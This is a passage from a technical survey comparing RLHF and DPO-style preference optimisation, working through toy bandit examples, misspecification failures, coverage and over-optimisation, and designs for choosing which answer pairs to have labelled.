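$$J_\beta(\theta)=r\,\big(1-\pi_\theta(3)\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\text{uniform}),\qquad \pi_\theta(3)=\frac{1}{1+e^\theta+e^{-\theta}}.$$

Moving $\theta$ away from zero in either direction makes action 3 less likely, because $e^\theta+e^{-\theta}$ is smallest at zero. For small $\theta$, the expected reward rises by about $r\theta^2/9$ and the penalty by $\beta\theta^2/3$. RLHF therefore improves on the uniform policy when $\beta<r/3$. Differentiating the full objective gives the same threshold, so for a larger $\beta$ the two methods agree.

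With $r=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the best values are $\theta\approx10$ and $\theta\approx-10$. RLHF puts almost all its probability on one of the two good actions, and which one is arbitrary. Its penalised value is 0.890, against 0.667 for DPO. An unrestricted policy could use both good actions and reach 0.959.

In this example, DPO fails at every $\beta$ only if the good actions have exactly equal rewards. If their rewards are 1 and 0.9, the same calculation gives DPO a solution of $\beta\theta\approx0.047$. At $\beta=0.1$ the policy is still poor, with an expected reward of 0.67, against 0.63 for the uniform policy. But at $\beta=0.01$, $\theta$ is 4.7 and DPO picks the best action 99% of the time. Gopalan and colleagues also describe the example's reward as degenerate and symmetric.

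### The same three actions with other winners

Shi and colleagues obtain the opposite result by swapping the restrictions, so that the reward model is linear in $\psi$ and the policy can be any distribution. The reward model now can't fit all the pairs at once, and by the calculation above it learns the same reward for all three actions. RLHF then stays at the uniform policy, while DPO recovers the true optimum. Nika and colleagues' bounds for unrealisable rewards favour DPO for a similar reason.

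Two more cases involve online DPO, which keeps collecting comparisons between actions drawn from its current policy. Shi and colleagues limit $\theta$ to values from −2 to 2 and set $\beta=1$. The penalised values in the table follow from the published constructions but do not appear in the paper.

| True rewards | Restricted to the one-parameter family | RLHF | DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
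| 1, 1, 0 ($\beta=0.1$) | policy | 0.890 | 0.667 | – |
| 1, 1, 0 ($\beta=0.1$) | reward model | 0.667 | 0.959 | – |
| 12, 12, 0 ($\beta=1$) | policy | 9.93 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 24, 12, 0 ($\beta=1$) | both | 15.6 | 15.6 | 20.3 |

In the third row, online DPO uses PILAF, a sampling scheme that mixes draws from the current policy with draws from sharper and flatter versions of it. PILAF makes each DPO step resemble a step on the true penalised objective, but only when the policy's implicit reward is already close to the true reward. In this example, the policy class prevents the implicit reward from getting that close, and training returns to $\theta=0$ from any starting point.

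In the last row, the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, so RLHF and ordinary DPO make the same mistake and stop at $\theta\approx0.76$. There, the upward push on $\theta$ from comparisons of action 1 with the others balances the downward push from comparisons of action 2 with action 3. In online DPO, the policy soon stops sampling action 2, so the downward push fades and $\theta$ rises to its limit of 2.

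When both classes exclude the truth and one contains the other, Shi and colleagues show that either RLHF or DPO can score higher. Some of their constructions are very artificial. In one, the reward class contains a single wrong function, so the reward model has nothing to learn. RLHF scores 0.729 and DPO 0.667 because the wrong function happens to favour a good action. In another, the policy must have $\theta\ge10$. A reward model that exaggerates the true differences leads RLHF to $\theta\approx20$, while DPO stops at 10. Both score about 0.890, with DPO higher by 0.0000045.

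### A sparse reward over two tokens

Shi and colleagues also compare how many labels the methods need when neither class is misspecified. Since shared linear features would make the methods equivalent, their construction uses answers of two tokens, $a$ and then $b$, with reward

$$r^*(a,b)=\beta\,w^\top\psi(a)+\beta\,\psi_1(a,b),$$

where $\psi_1$ is the first coordinate of $\psi(a,b)$. Only $k$ of the $d$ entries of $w$ are non-zero. The second token's features depend on the first token through a vector $v$ with mostly non-zero entries: $\psi_1(a,b)=\psi_1(b)+v^\top\psi(a)$.

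A reward model scores the finished answer and needs only the sparse vector $w$ for the first token. A policy has to choose the first token before the second exists, so the probability of $a$ must reflect how good the possible continuations are. If the reference policy draws the second token from the same distribution whatever the first token was, then

$$\log\mathbb E_{b\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\big(\psi_1(a,b)\big)=v^\top\psi(a)+\text{constant}.$$

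The policy's parameter for the first token is therefore $w+v$, which is not sparse. Shi and colleagues prove that a reward estimator limited to $k$ non-zero entries has a squared error of order $k\log d/n$ on the compared pairs, whereas DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$ once $n$ is large enough. With $d=1{,}000$ and $k=10$, $k\log d$ is about 69, so the error rates differ by a factor of about 14, ignoring constants.

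The advantage comes from the sparse estimator, because an ordinary logistic regression for the reward would also have $d$ free coefficients and an error of order $d/n$. The sparse estimator must in principle search every set of $k$ features, of which there are about $10^{23}$ for these values. Shi and colleagues offer a practical alternative that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, with an error bound of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. However, their lower bound for DPO requires $n$ of order at least $d^2\log d$, and at that size the practical estimator's guarantee is weaker than DPO's $d/n$. The proved separation therefore depends on the exhaustive search.

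The construction also fixes the second token's parameter at its true value and uses only answers that repeat one token. It shows that a sparse reward can require a dense policy, but it does not measure how much this harms ordinary training.

### DPO as a weighted projection

The failures above share an explanation, which Gopalan and colleagues state for any smoothly parametrised policy. Let $\mathcal R$ be the set of implicit rewards $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ that the policy class can express, and let $n_{a,a'}$ be the number of comparisons between $a$ and $a'$. Leaving out the context, DPO with exact label frequencies finds

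$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\sum_{a,a'}n_{a,a'}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*_{a,a'}\,\|\,p^{\,r}_{a,a'}\big),$$

where $p^*_{a,a'}$ is the true probability that $a$ beats $a'$ and $p^{\,r}_{a,a'}$ is the probability under reward $r$. In geometric terms, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of expressible rewards.

The counts enter because the loss is a sum over comparisons. For one pair, the expected loss is the entropy of the true label distribution plus the divergence in the formula. The entropy does not depend on the policy, and a pair that appears fifty times contributes its divergence fifty times. If $\mathcal R$ contains the true reward, every divergence can be zero at once and the counts have no effect on the answer. Otherwise, reducing the error on one pair increases it on another, and DPO gives more weight to the pairs that occur more often.

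Their example of preference reversal is the three-response problem with rewards 2, 3 and 1, which has the same policy family and reference policy as the cases above. To reproduce its own label probabilities, each pair requires a different parameter:

- Action 1 against action 3 requires $\beta\theta=1$.
- Action 1 against action 2 requires $\beta\theta=-0.5$.
- Action 2 against action 3 requires $\beta\theta=-2$.

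Action 2 is the best, so a good policy has a negative $\theta$. But if the data consist mostly of comparisons between actions 1 and 3, DPO chooses a positive $\theta$. This makes action 2 the least likely of the three, and the expected reward falls below that of the reference policy. An accurate reward model followed by exact policy optimisation could not lower the expected reward, because staying at the reference policy is always an option.

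The derivative of the loss at $\theta=0$ shows how uneven the data must be. The reversal occurs when

$$n_{13}>2n_{12}+1.65\,n_{23}.$$

If the other two pairs have five comparisons each, DPO fails only when there are at least 19 comparisons between actions 1 and 3. Drawing both actions from the uniform reference policy would make the three counts roughly equal, and DPO would then move in the right direction. The failure can therefore occur with a uniform reference policy only if the comparisons come from another source, as they do when other models wrote the answers.

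In this example, a positive $\theta$ lowers the expected reward by at most 0.155, whatever the counts and $\beta$. Always choosing the best action would raise it by 1, so most of the loss relative to that policy comes from the missed improvement.

### How AuxDPO repairs the example

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the implicit reward so that it can fit the labels without distorting the policy. The method starts from what RLHF does when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays close to the reference. In the three-action example, the optimal parameter is then approximately

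$$\theta^*\approx\frac{r^*(1)-r^*(2)}{2\beta}.$$

Raising the rewards of actions 1 and 2 by the same amount does not change this value, because an increase in $\theta$ helps one action as much as it hurts the other. AuxDPO allows exactly these changes by fitting the reward $\beta\theta\,(1,-1,0)+(c,c,0)$, with $c$ free, to the comparisons.

The extra variable removes the conflict. The values $\beta\theta=-0.5$ and $c=1.5$ give rewards of 1, 2 and 0, which have the same differences as the true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. All three pairs fit perfectly, so their counts no longer matter, and $\theta$ has the value that RLHF would produce under the large-$\beta$ approximation.

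For general policies, the allowed changes are those that do not alter the gradient of expected reward at the reference policy. AuxDPO gives each comparison two auxiliary variables, one for the winner and one for the loser, and a penalty keeps them close to the allowed changes. Without this penalty, the auxiliary variables could fit all the labels and the policy would learn nothing.

The bandit experiment also includes two variants of DPO. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss, and DPOP adds a penalty for making preferred answers less likely. The unbalanced dataset has 50 comparisons between actions 1 and 3 and five for each of the other pairs, while the balanced dataset has ten for every pair. Actions 1, 2 and 3 have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so the uniform policy has an expected reward of 1.

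| Method | Unbalanced: $\theta$ | Unbalanced: reward | Balanced: $\theta$ | Balanced: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.40 | 0.895 | −0.43 | 1.17 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.969 | −0.10 | 1.03 |
| DPOP | 0.10 | 0.969 | – | – |
| AuxDPO | −0.50 | 1.199 | −0.50 | 1.20 |

With unbalanced data, DPO gives the three actions probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, while AuxDPO gives them 0.19, 0.51 and 0.30. With balanced data, AuxDPO's advantage over DPO is only 0.03. AuxDPO reaches the same parameter on both datasets, as the theory predicts.

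Gopalan and colleagues do not give the value of $\beta$, but solving DPO's equation with $\beta=1$ reproduces both reported parameters. The large-$\beta$ approximation is poor at that value. Maximising the penalised objective exactly gives $\theta\approx-1.0$ and a reward of about 1.42. AuxDPO therefore corrects the direction of DPO's error but stops about halfway to the RLHF solution. Its guarantee applies only when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy near the reference.

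### Failures measured against a different target

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) use tabular policies in *Explicit Preference Optimization* to construct failures that do not depend on a restricted policy. As in the experiment in *Beyond RLHF*, the learner must match a target policy $\pi^*$, and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, here with reward $\log\pi^*$.

The interpolation test checks whether a method moves from the reference policy to the target as the penalty weakens. It uses three responses with target probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With a very strong penalty, every method stayed at the reference. With a penalty of $10^{-5}$, DPO, IPO and a DPO variant based on another divergence put their probability on the first response. Only the proposed method, EXPO, reached the target.

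In *Beyond RLHF*, DPO collapses for the same reason as ordinary RLHF. Its solution is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(\pi^*)^{1/\beta}$, which concentrates on the most likely response under $\pi^*$ as $\beta$ shrinks. Hu and colleagues also point out that the interpolation disappears if each prompt has only two responses and one label, as in some public datasets. DPO can then keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between winner and loser, and the minimiser no longer depends on the reference policy.

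The preservation test has two equally common prompts. For the first, the reference policy already equals the target, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For the second, the target is 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, but the reference is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A method passes if it keeps the policy unchanged on the first prompt and improves it on the second. EXPO did both over a broad range of penalties, and none of the other methods did. Hu and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that no loss in a broad family including DPO and IPO can do both.

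With these numbers, exact DPO takes the policy further from the target on the second prompt at every finite $\beta$. The first and third responses have equal rewards, so DPO keeps their reference ratio of three to one at every $\beta$. It only lowers the second response's probability, which was already correct.

The version of EXPO in these tests combines two terms. The first is the DPO loss with $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference, which is the average of $\log(1+\pi_\theta(y_l)/\pi_\theta(y_w))$ over comparisons with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$. The second penalises departures from the actual reference policy. When the reference equals the target, the same policy minimises both terms, so the penalty strength does not change the optimal policy.

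These tests do not favour RLHF over DPO. With a tabular policy and an accurate reward model, RLHF returns the same policy as DPO, so it fails in the same way. Both methods correctly maximise the penalised reward. On the second prompt, DPO's change raises the expected reward because the second response is the worst of the three. The result is a failure only if the aim is to reproduce the spread of human preferences.

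### Large networks are less restricted

A policy with one or two parameters may be a poor model of a network with billions. In the three-action examples, making one good action more likely necessarily makes another less likely. A large network can usually raise the probability of two particular answers at once, so the conflict that causes the failure may be weak or absent.

Gopalan and colleagues reply that a language model has far fewer parameters than possible answers, so the rewards it can express form a surface of much lower dimension than the space of all rewards, and a typical reward does not lie exactly on it. In the talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan (2025) accepted that DPO is sound for infinitely expressive models and attributed the failures to the finite number of parameters in real ones.

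This answer shows that some error exists, but not that it is large. Suppose the policy class contains an implicit reward within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward for every answer. Each reward difference is then wrong by at most $2\varepsilon$, and the divergence between two Bradley–Terry probabilities is at most one eighth of the squared error in the reward difference. With unlimited labels, DPO's average divergence over the compared pairs is therefore at most $\varepsilon^2/2$. A flexible network can make this bound very small. But the bound applies only to the average, so a pair that almost never appears in the data can still have a large error.

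Shi and colleagues instead point to the relative difficulty of the two learning problems. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a policy must account for the value of all possible continuations at every token. A policy network can therefore be too small for its task even when a reward model of the same size is large enough.

They used GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, to test the effect of capacity, with another model as the true reward. RLHF outperformed online DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward. When they trained the whole policy but only the last block and output layer of the reward model, online DPO did better. Gopalan and colleagues also found that AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO when few of a language model's weights were trainable.

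These experiments show that the mechanism works in real networks when the experimenter restricts them, but not how restrictive a fully trained network is. A more direct test, based on the projection formula, would be to retrain with the same pairs and label probabilities, changing only how often each pair appears. With enough labels for every pair and complete optimisation, a policy class that can express the true reward should give the same policy each time. Any remaining difference between the policies would measure how much the restriction matters.

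## Simulations of which comparisons are collected

The choice of pairs matters even when the policy class is realisable, because labels are scarce and a comparison gives information only about the features in which its two actions differ. Coverage is how well the comparisons span the feature directions that a good policy depends on. Some simulations give the learner a fixed dataset with poor coverage and test how cautious it should be, while others let the learner choose which pairs to compare.

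### A direction that nobody compares

Take again the answers that earn two points for each correct fact and lose one for every hundred words. Suppose that labellers only ever see two answers of equal length, one with one more fact than the other. Every feature difference is then $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$, and the covariance matrix of feature differences is

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

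The zero in the lower right corner means that the labels carry no information about the weight on length, so every value of that weight fits them equally well.

The policy may still have to choose between answers of different lengths. For example, answer A has three facts in 200 words and a true reward of 4, and answer B has five facts in 800 words and a true reward of 2. If the solver starts the length weight at zero, the weight stays there, and a correct weight on facts gives fitted rewards of 6 for A and 10 for B, so the worse answer ranks higher. A length weight of −3 would cause the opposite error. A would then get a fitted reward of 0 and rank below an answer with two facts in 100 words, which would get 1 although its true reward is 3.

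A direction may also appear in only a few comparisons, rather than in none. Suppose some of 1,000 comparisons show two answers that contain the same number of facts but differ in length by 100 words. The table gives large-sample values for this example, calculated from the logistic model.

| Length comparisons among 1,000 | Standard error, facts weight | Standard error, length weight | Chance of ranking B above A |
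|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 7% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 32% |

The approximation is crude for ten comparisons, but the pattern is clear. The ranking of A and B becomes unreliable even though the facts weight is accurate in every row, because the ranking depends mostly on length.

### A bad action overrated, a good one distrusted

With a tabular policy, coverage depends on how often each action appears in the data. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, measure the coverage of a policy $\pi$ by

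$$C(\pi)=\sum_x\rho(x)\sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the policy that supplied the actions. Guarantees for cautious methods depend on $C$ for the good policy that the learner should match. The guarantee for ordinary DPO depends on the largest $C$ of any policy, so the data must cover bad actions too.

The simulation has one context and three actions with mean rewards of 1, 1.5 and 1. The actions appear in the data with probabilities 0.04, 0.93 and 0.03. Always choosing action 2, the best action, gives $C=1.08$, but always choosing action 3 gives $C=33$. If the two actions in a pair are drawn independently, action 3 is compared with action 2 in only about 6 of every 100 comparisons. In five comparisons between them, action 3 wins the majority roughly 30% of the time, so a small dataset can make it look like the best action.

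The simulation compares DPO with two cautious methods. Chi-squared preference optimisation ($\chi^2$PO) adds a steep penalty for giving an action much more probability than the reference policy does. PEPO, which Barla and colleagues propose, splits the comparisons into separate subsets and fits a DPO-style policy to each. It then scores each action by the lowest implicit reward it gets from any of these policies, measured relative to the average action in the data. The estimates for a rare action vary widely between subsets, so its score tends to be low.

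When the reference policy equals $\pi_{\text{data}}$, both cautious methods beat DPO. But this reference picks the best action 93% of the time and loses only 0.035 in expected reward, so a method that stays close to it will do well.

The second experiment keeps the data and changes the reference policy, which now puts 99.95% of its probability on action 3. DPO uses $\beta=0.001$, so an estimated advantage of 0.0083 is enough to outweigh the reference. It still follows noisy estimates and can overrate a bad action. $\chi^2$PO fails because it treats the best action as poorly measured, although that action is common in the data and rare only under the reference. In a variant without the KL penalty, Barla and colleagues give the chi-squared penalty a weight of 40. Even with exact rewards, this objective would move less than 0.001% of the probability to the best action, so more labels could not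 help.

PEPO finds the best action in both settings once the dataset is large enough. It does not need $\pi_{\text{data}}$ as an input, whereas $\chi^2$PO needs either $\pi_{\text{data}}$ or a reference policy that matches it. An experimenter always has this information, but a developer who trains on answers from someone else's model usually does not.

PEPO's guarantee covers only tabular policies and requires far more subsets than seem useful. In a second bandit with 20 actions, three subsets worked best, whereas the theorem's formula gives 32 at 95% confidence. Splitting the data leaves each fit with fewer comparisons, so a log-linear version would need a different analysis of how many subsets to use.

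### Optimism online and caution offline

Mei and colleagues build caution, or its opposite, into the reward fit. Value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO) chooses

$$\hat r=\arg\min_r\Big\{\ell(r)-s\,\alpha\max_\pi J_\beta(r,\pi)\Big\},$$

where $\ell$ is the logistic loss summed over comparisons, $J_\beta(r,\pi)$ is the penalised objective under reward $r$, and $\alpha>0$ sets the strength of the added term. Online, where the learner collects new comparisons from its current policy, $s=1$. The fit then leans towards rewards that promise a high value, and the policy tries the actions behind that promise. Offline, $s=-1$ and the fit leans towards rewards that promise little.

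Adding a constant to the reward would raise the promised value without changing the fit. Mei and colleagues rule this out by requiring the reward to average zero under a fixed calibration policy. Suppose that this is the reference policy. The closed form gives $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$, and the best achievable value is the average of $\beta\log Z$. Averaging the closed form over the reference policy makes the left side zero, so

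$$\max_\pi J_\beta(r,\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb E_x D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_r\big).$$

VPO therefore needs no separate reward model. It adds this divergence, times $\alpha$, to the summed DPO loss offline and subtracts it online.

The offline term helps in the example of A and B. Suppose that these are the only two answers, the reference policy picks each half the time, $\beta=1$, and the labels fix only the facts weight. DPO started from a length weight of zero picks B 98% of the time and earns 2.04. In VPO, every length weight fits the labels equally well, so the offline term selects the one with the smallest divergence, −2/3, which gives A and B equal rewards. The policy therefore stays at the reference and earns 3.

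Online, the same term pushes the two rewards apart, so the policy tries one answer more often. But VPO draws both answers in a comparison from the current policy, so a policy that picks B 98% of the time compares A with B in only 3.5% of rounds. Too much optimism can therefore slow the correction of a mistake.

Mei and colleagues ran VPO on their 10-action bandit and their 50-action linear problem, with $\beta=5$ for the online linear problem and $\beta=1$ elsewhere. They also used the reference policy as the calibration policy, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The baseline fits the rewards by maximum likelihood without VPO's added term.

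Cumulative regret, the sum of the optimality gaps over all rounds, measures online performance. With a suitable $\alpha$, VPO has slightly higher regret than the baseline in the first 100 rounds but lower regret in the long run. Offline, VPO's optimality gap is consistently smaller than the baseline's, and both methods improve with more data. Mei and colleagues plot these results but do not state how large the advantage is.

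The 10-action bandit leaves little room to improve on the reference policy. At $\beta=1$ and with rewards between 0 and 1, that policy has an expected regularised gap of only about 0.04, calculated from the closed form. A learner therefore cannot do badly if it stays near the reference policy, but it can if it fits a few noisy labels without restraint. The offline result shows that caution helps in this situation, but a better test would use a reference policy with more room for improvement.

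### What the regret bounds add

For linear rewards, Mei and colleagues prove that VPO's regularised regret over $T$ online rounds is at most of order

$$e^{\,2C+C/\beta}\sqrt{dT},$$

up to logarithmic factors, when the calibration and reference policies are the same. As before, $C$ bounds the length of the parameters. The average regret per round therefore falls like $1/\sqrt T$. The $2C$ in the exponent probably comes from the flat ends of the logistic function, where labels say little about the size of a reward difference. The $C/\beta$ probably reflects how rarely the current policy may choose an action that the reference policy chooses often.

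The simulation does not test this factor, because it does not vary $C$ systematically. In the 50-action problem, rescaling the features to length at most 1 gives a typical $C$ of about 5.8 and a factor of about 320,000 at $\beta=5$. With all other constants set to 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret for well over a billion rounds.

The factor also appears in the theorem's recommended $\alpha$, which is about 0.00001 for 1,000 rounds in this problem. That value practically removes the optimism. The $\alpha$ that works in the simulation is probably much larger. An experimenter can find it by comparing true regrets, which a developer cannot see.

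The offline theorem sets $\alpha=\sqrt n$ and bounds the gap by a term of order $1/\sqrt n$ multiplied by coverage factors. One factor depends on the learned policy as well as the best one. Barla and colleagues point out that this in effect requires coverage of all policies, so a single direction that no comparison covers can make the bound useless, even though VPO handles the example of A and B well.

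Other methods for linear preference bandits have a similar weakness. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* surveys several whose regret is of order $d\sqrt T/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible reward differences. (The paper uses $\kappa$ for the reciprocal.) If rewards range from −5 to 5, $1/\kappa$ is above 22,000.

The same paper proves a bound whose leading term does not contain $1/\kappa$. Its algorithm, GINOP, chooses both actions at once, maximising the sum of their estimated rewards plus the uncertainty about the difference between them. This uncertainty is zero for identical actions, so the rule favours distinct actions until the learner has learned enough. Over time, the learner mostly compares good actions with nearly equal rewards, where the slope of the logistic function is close to its maximum of $\tfrac14$. The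 factor $1/\kappa$ remains in a lower-order term that accounts for the early rounds.

An experimenter could check whether late regret grows exponentially as $\omega^*$ is lengthened. Mei and colleagues' 10-action bandit is unsuitable for this because its rewards differ by less than 1, which keeps $1/\kappa$ below 5.1.

### Old comparisons as a head start

A learner may begin with a batch of old comparisons and then receive numerical scores for the actions it tries. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* studies this case with posterior sampling. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the reward parameter $\omega$, draws a parameter from it each round, takes the best action under that parameter, and updates the distribution with the observed score. In the warm-started version, the old comparisons update the distribution before the first round.

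How much the comparisons should count depends on the rater's competence, which the paper describes with two numbers. The rater works from an imperfect copy of the true parameter,

$$\tilde\omega\sim\mathcal N(\omega,\,I/\lambda^2),\qquad P(a\succ a')=\sigma\big(b\,(a-a')^\top\tilde\omega\big).$$

Actions are feature vectors, $\lambda$ measures how well the rater knows the reward, and $b$ measures how deliberate the rater is. At $b=0$ the labels are coin flips, and in the limit of large $b$ the rater always picks the action that looks better. The exact update is intractable, so the practical algorithm adds random noise to the scores, drops each comparison with probability one half, perturbs the prior, and solves the resulting convex problem to get an approximate draw from the posterior.

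The standard simulation has ten actions, four features, 20 old comparisons and 100 online rounds, with results averaged over five runs. The baselines include posterior sampling without the old comparisons and a version of DPO that occasionally explores at random. Warm-starting with only five comparisons from a "mediocre" rater ($b=5$) reduced regret by 25–50%.

That rater is still quite reliable. If two actions differ by half a point, a rater with $b=5$ and accurate knowledge picks the better one 92% of the time, compared with 62% under the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. At the standard value of $\lambda=100$, the rater's weights are also off by only about 0.01 each.

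The algorithm normally receives the true $b$ and $\lambda$, which are known only in a simulation. The paper tests this dependence by giving the algorithm wrong values, by estimating $b$ from the comparisons, and by replacing the rater with one who always picks the action that looks better. Performance drops with wrong or estimated values, but the method still beats its baselines in all three tests. These tests support the method better than its theory does. For ten equally common actions, the theorem on identifying the best action from comparisons alone requires well over 1,000 comparisons at 90% confidence, while the simulations use five or 20.

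### Choosing pairs before anyone labels them

If generating answers is cheap and labelling them is expensive, a developer can generate many answers and label only the most useful pairs. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* derives a rule for this choice. Near the optimum, the regularised gap is roughly a quadratic function of the parameter error. A matrix $I$, the covariance of the policy's features under the optimal policy, weights the error by how much it changes the policy. The covariance of the error is roughly proportional to $\Sigma_D^{-1}/n$, where $\Sigma_D$ is the covariance matrix of feature differences under the sampling design $D$. The rule therefore chooses the design that minimises

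$$\operatorname{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\big).$$

The paper proves upper and lower bounds on DPO's gap that both contain this quantity, so the rule captures the effect of the design up to constants.

For a policy that only has to choose between A and B, the feature difference is $(2,6)$. If a share $q$ of the labels goes to length comparisons and the rest to fact comparisons, the criterion is proportional to $4/(1-q)+36/q$, which is smallest at $q=75\%$. This ignores that a comparison with a lopsided outcome is less informative, and accounting for it through the slope of the logistic function changes the best share to 69%. With either share, ranking A and B equally well takes only 10–12% fewer labels than with an even split. A 1% share requires about 47 times as many labels as the best one, so avoiding a neglected direction matters much more than finding the exact optimum.

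The simulations compare four designs. The oracle design computes the criterion with the true optimal parameter, and the plug-in design uses the reference policy's parameter instead. The third design samples pairs uniformly, and the fourth draws actions in proportion to their reference probabilities. In the tabular test, the oracle and plug-in designs have almost the same small gap and clearly beat the other two. Sampling by reference probability barely improves with more labels. Two actions with reference probabilities of 1% each would be compared with each other in about one comparison in 5,000.

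In the linear contextual test, the features are the context, the action and their elementwise product, and the reference policy is concentrated on a few actions. The plug-in design again performs nearly as well as the oracle. Uniform sampling is worse mainly when labels are few, and reference-weighted sampling is poor and erratic. The paper plots the gains as curves and gives no percentages.

The oracle needs the answer to the learning problem before collecting any data, so only the plug-in result is of practical interest. But the tabular test favours the plug-in design because it draws rewards with a small variance. The optimal policy then differs little from the reference, and the logistic slope is nearly the same for every pair. Both advantages disappear when reward differences are large. A pair whose rewards differ by 5 gives about 1/38 as much information as an equally spaced pair with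 equal rewards, but the criterion treats them alike. The paper's guarantee for the plug-in design also weakens as the optimal parameter moves away from the reference.

### Choosing pairs for a biased judge

A language model can label comparisons more cheaply than people, but its preferences may be biased. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds this bias to the Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds of a judge's label are $\Delta^\top\omega+w^\top\eta$, where $\Delta$ is the feature difference, $w$ contains features that predict the bias, and $\eta$ contains their unknown weights. A smaller set of human labels follows the same model without the bias term.

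Estimating the bias uses up some of the information about the reward. If $A$ is the information matrix for $\omega$, $D$ the matrix for $\eta$, and $E$ the block that links them, the remaining information is

$$A-E\,D^{-1}E^\top.$$

Suppose a judge tends to pick whichever answer comes first. If the answer with more facts always comes first, we cannot tell from the judge's labels whether a choice reflects a preference for facts or for the first position. The remaining information about the preference for facts is zero, although $A$ is not. Reversing the order in half the pairs separates the two effects. The NAOD design rule applies the same kind of trace criterion as above to the remaining information, including the logistic slope.

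Du and colleagues compare NAOD with random selection and with a matched rule that uses $A$ alone. In a problem with one reward parameter and three types of comparison, they ran 6,000 repetitions at each of four sample sizes from 240 to 15,360. The measured policy losses closely matched the theoretical values for all three designs. On archived human and model judgements of chatbot answers, estimated policy regret was 29% lower with NAOD than with the matched rule.

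Using NAOD requires knowing which features $w$ predict the bias. A simulation can supply them, but a developer has to learn them from earlier cases that both people and the judge labelled. Du and colleagues test how much this increases the loss. In a problem with two types of comparison, the theoretical loss, multiplied by the sample size, is 1.02 when the bias features are known and 2.04 when there are only a quarter as many earlier cases as current labels. The simulated losses are close to the theoretical ones and deviate most when there are the fewest earlier cases.

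Learning the features can reverse the ranking of the designs. With 960 judge labels and few earlier cases, the rule that ignores the bias did better than NAOD. The two rules were about equal when there were as many earlier cases as current labels, and NAOD did better when there were twice as many. These tests supplied one human label for every judge label, which is generous for a method meant to save human labels.

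### Choosing the next pair as labels arrive

An adaptive rule can avoid the oracle's problem by estimating the parameter as comparisons come in. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply this idea in *Adaptive Simulation Experiment for Large Language Model Policy Optimization* to ready-made candidates, such as combinations of a system prompt and a sampling temperature. Their method, LLM-PO, searches for the best candidate without training a policy, and stops when confidence in the choice is high enough.

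Let $z_i$ be the feature difference between candidate $i$ and the current leader. For linear rewards, the rule chooses the share of labels for each pair to maximise

$$\min_i\frac{(\hat\omega^\top z_i)^2}{2\,z_i^\top H^{-1}z_i},$$

where $H$ is the information matrix, again including the logistic slope. The fraction compares the squared reward difference with the variance of its estimate. The rule thus concentrates labels where they help most to separate the leader from its hardest rival, while a minimum number of exploratory comparisons guards against a poor early estimate.

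The linear test has 32 candidates with six features each, and 496 possible pairs. The baselines compare all pairs in turn, choose pairs at random, mostly compare the leader with its strongest rival, or use adapted versions of two duelling-bandit methods. All the baselines fit the same logistic model. At a target error rate of 5%, LLM-PO stopped after 6,542 comparisons on average, 56–72% fewer than the roughly 15,000 to 23,000 the baselines needed.

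Part of the difficulty is proving that the leader is best. In a separate test with 16 candidates and no features, neighbouring candidates differ by about 0.13 points, so the better one wins only 53% of comparisons. LLM-PO identified the best candidate almost every time after a few thousand comparisons, while three of the simpler baselines had not met the stopping rule after 30,000 comparisons. For this test, Hu and colleagues replaced the stopping threshold in their theorem with a heuristic one, and its error rate was well below the 5% target.

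The 32-candidate simulation uses the true parameter $\omega^*$ to generate the features, although LLM-PO does not use it to choose pairs. Each feature vector is a multiple of $\omega^*$ plus random noise, which gives the features about 50% more variance in the direction of $\omega^*$ than in any other. Random pairs therefore differ more than usual in the direction that determines the reward. Features describing real prompts and temperatures may vary mostly in ways that do not affect quality, and a test with such features would show whether the savings persist.

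## Simulations with disagreeing, drifting or noisy labels

Most of the simulations so far generate every label from one fixed reward using the Bradley–Terry rule. Real raters disagree, change their minds and make mistakes. Two studies model such raters by adapting the trigonometric bandit of Li and colleagues. One adds a second group of raters, and the other lets the true parameter change over time. In both, changing the parameter or features also alters something else, which affects what the results mean.

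### Two groups and one shared parameter

Ordinary DPO averages its loss over all comparisons, so a large group of raters counts for more than a small one. Ramesh and colleagues instead minimise the loss of the group that the policy fits worst:

$$\min_\theta\max_{g}\ \mathcal L_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\max_{\alpha}\ \sum_g\alpha_g\,\mathcal L_g(\theta),$$

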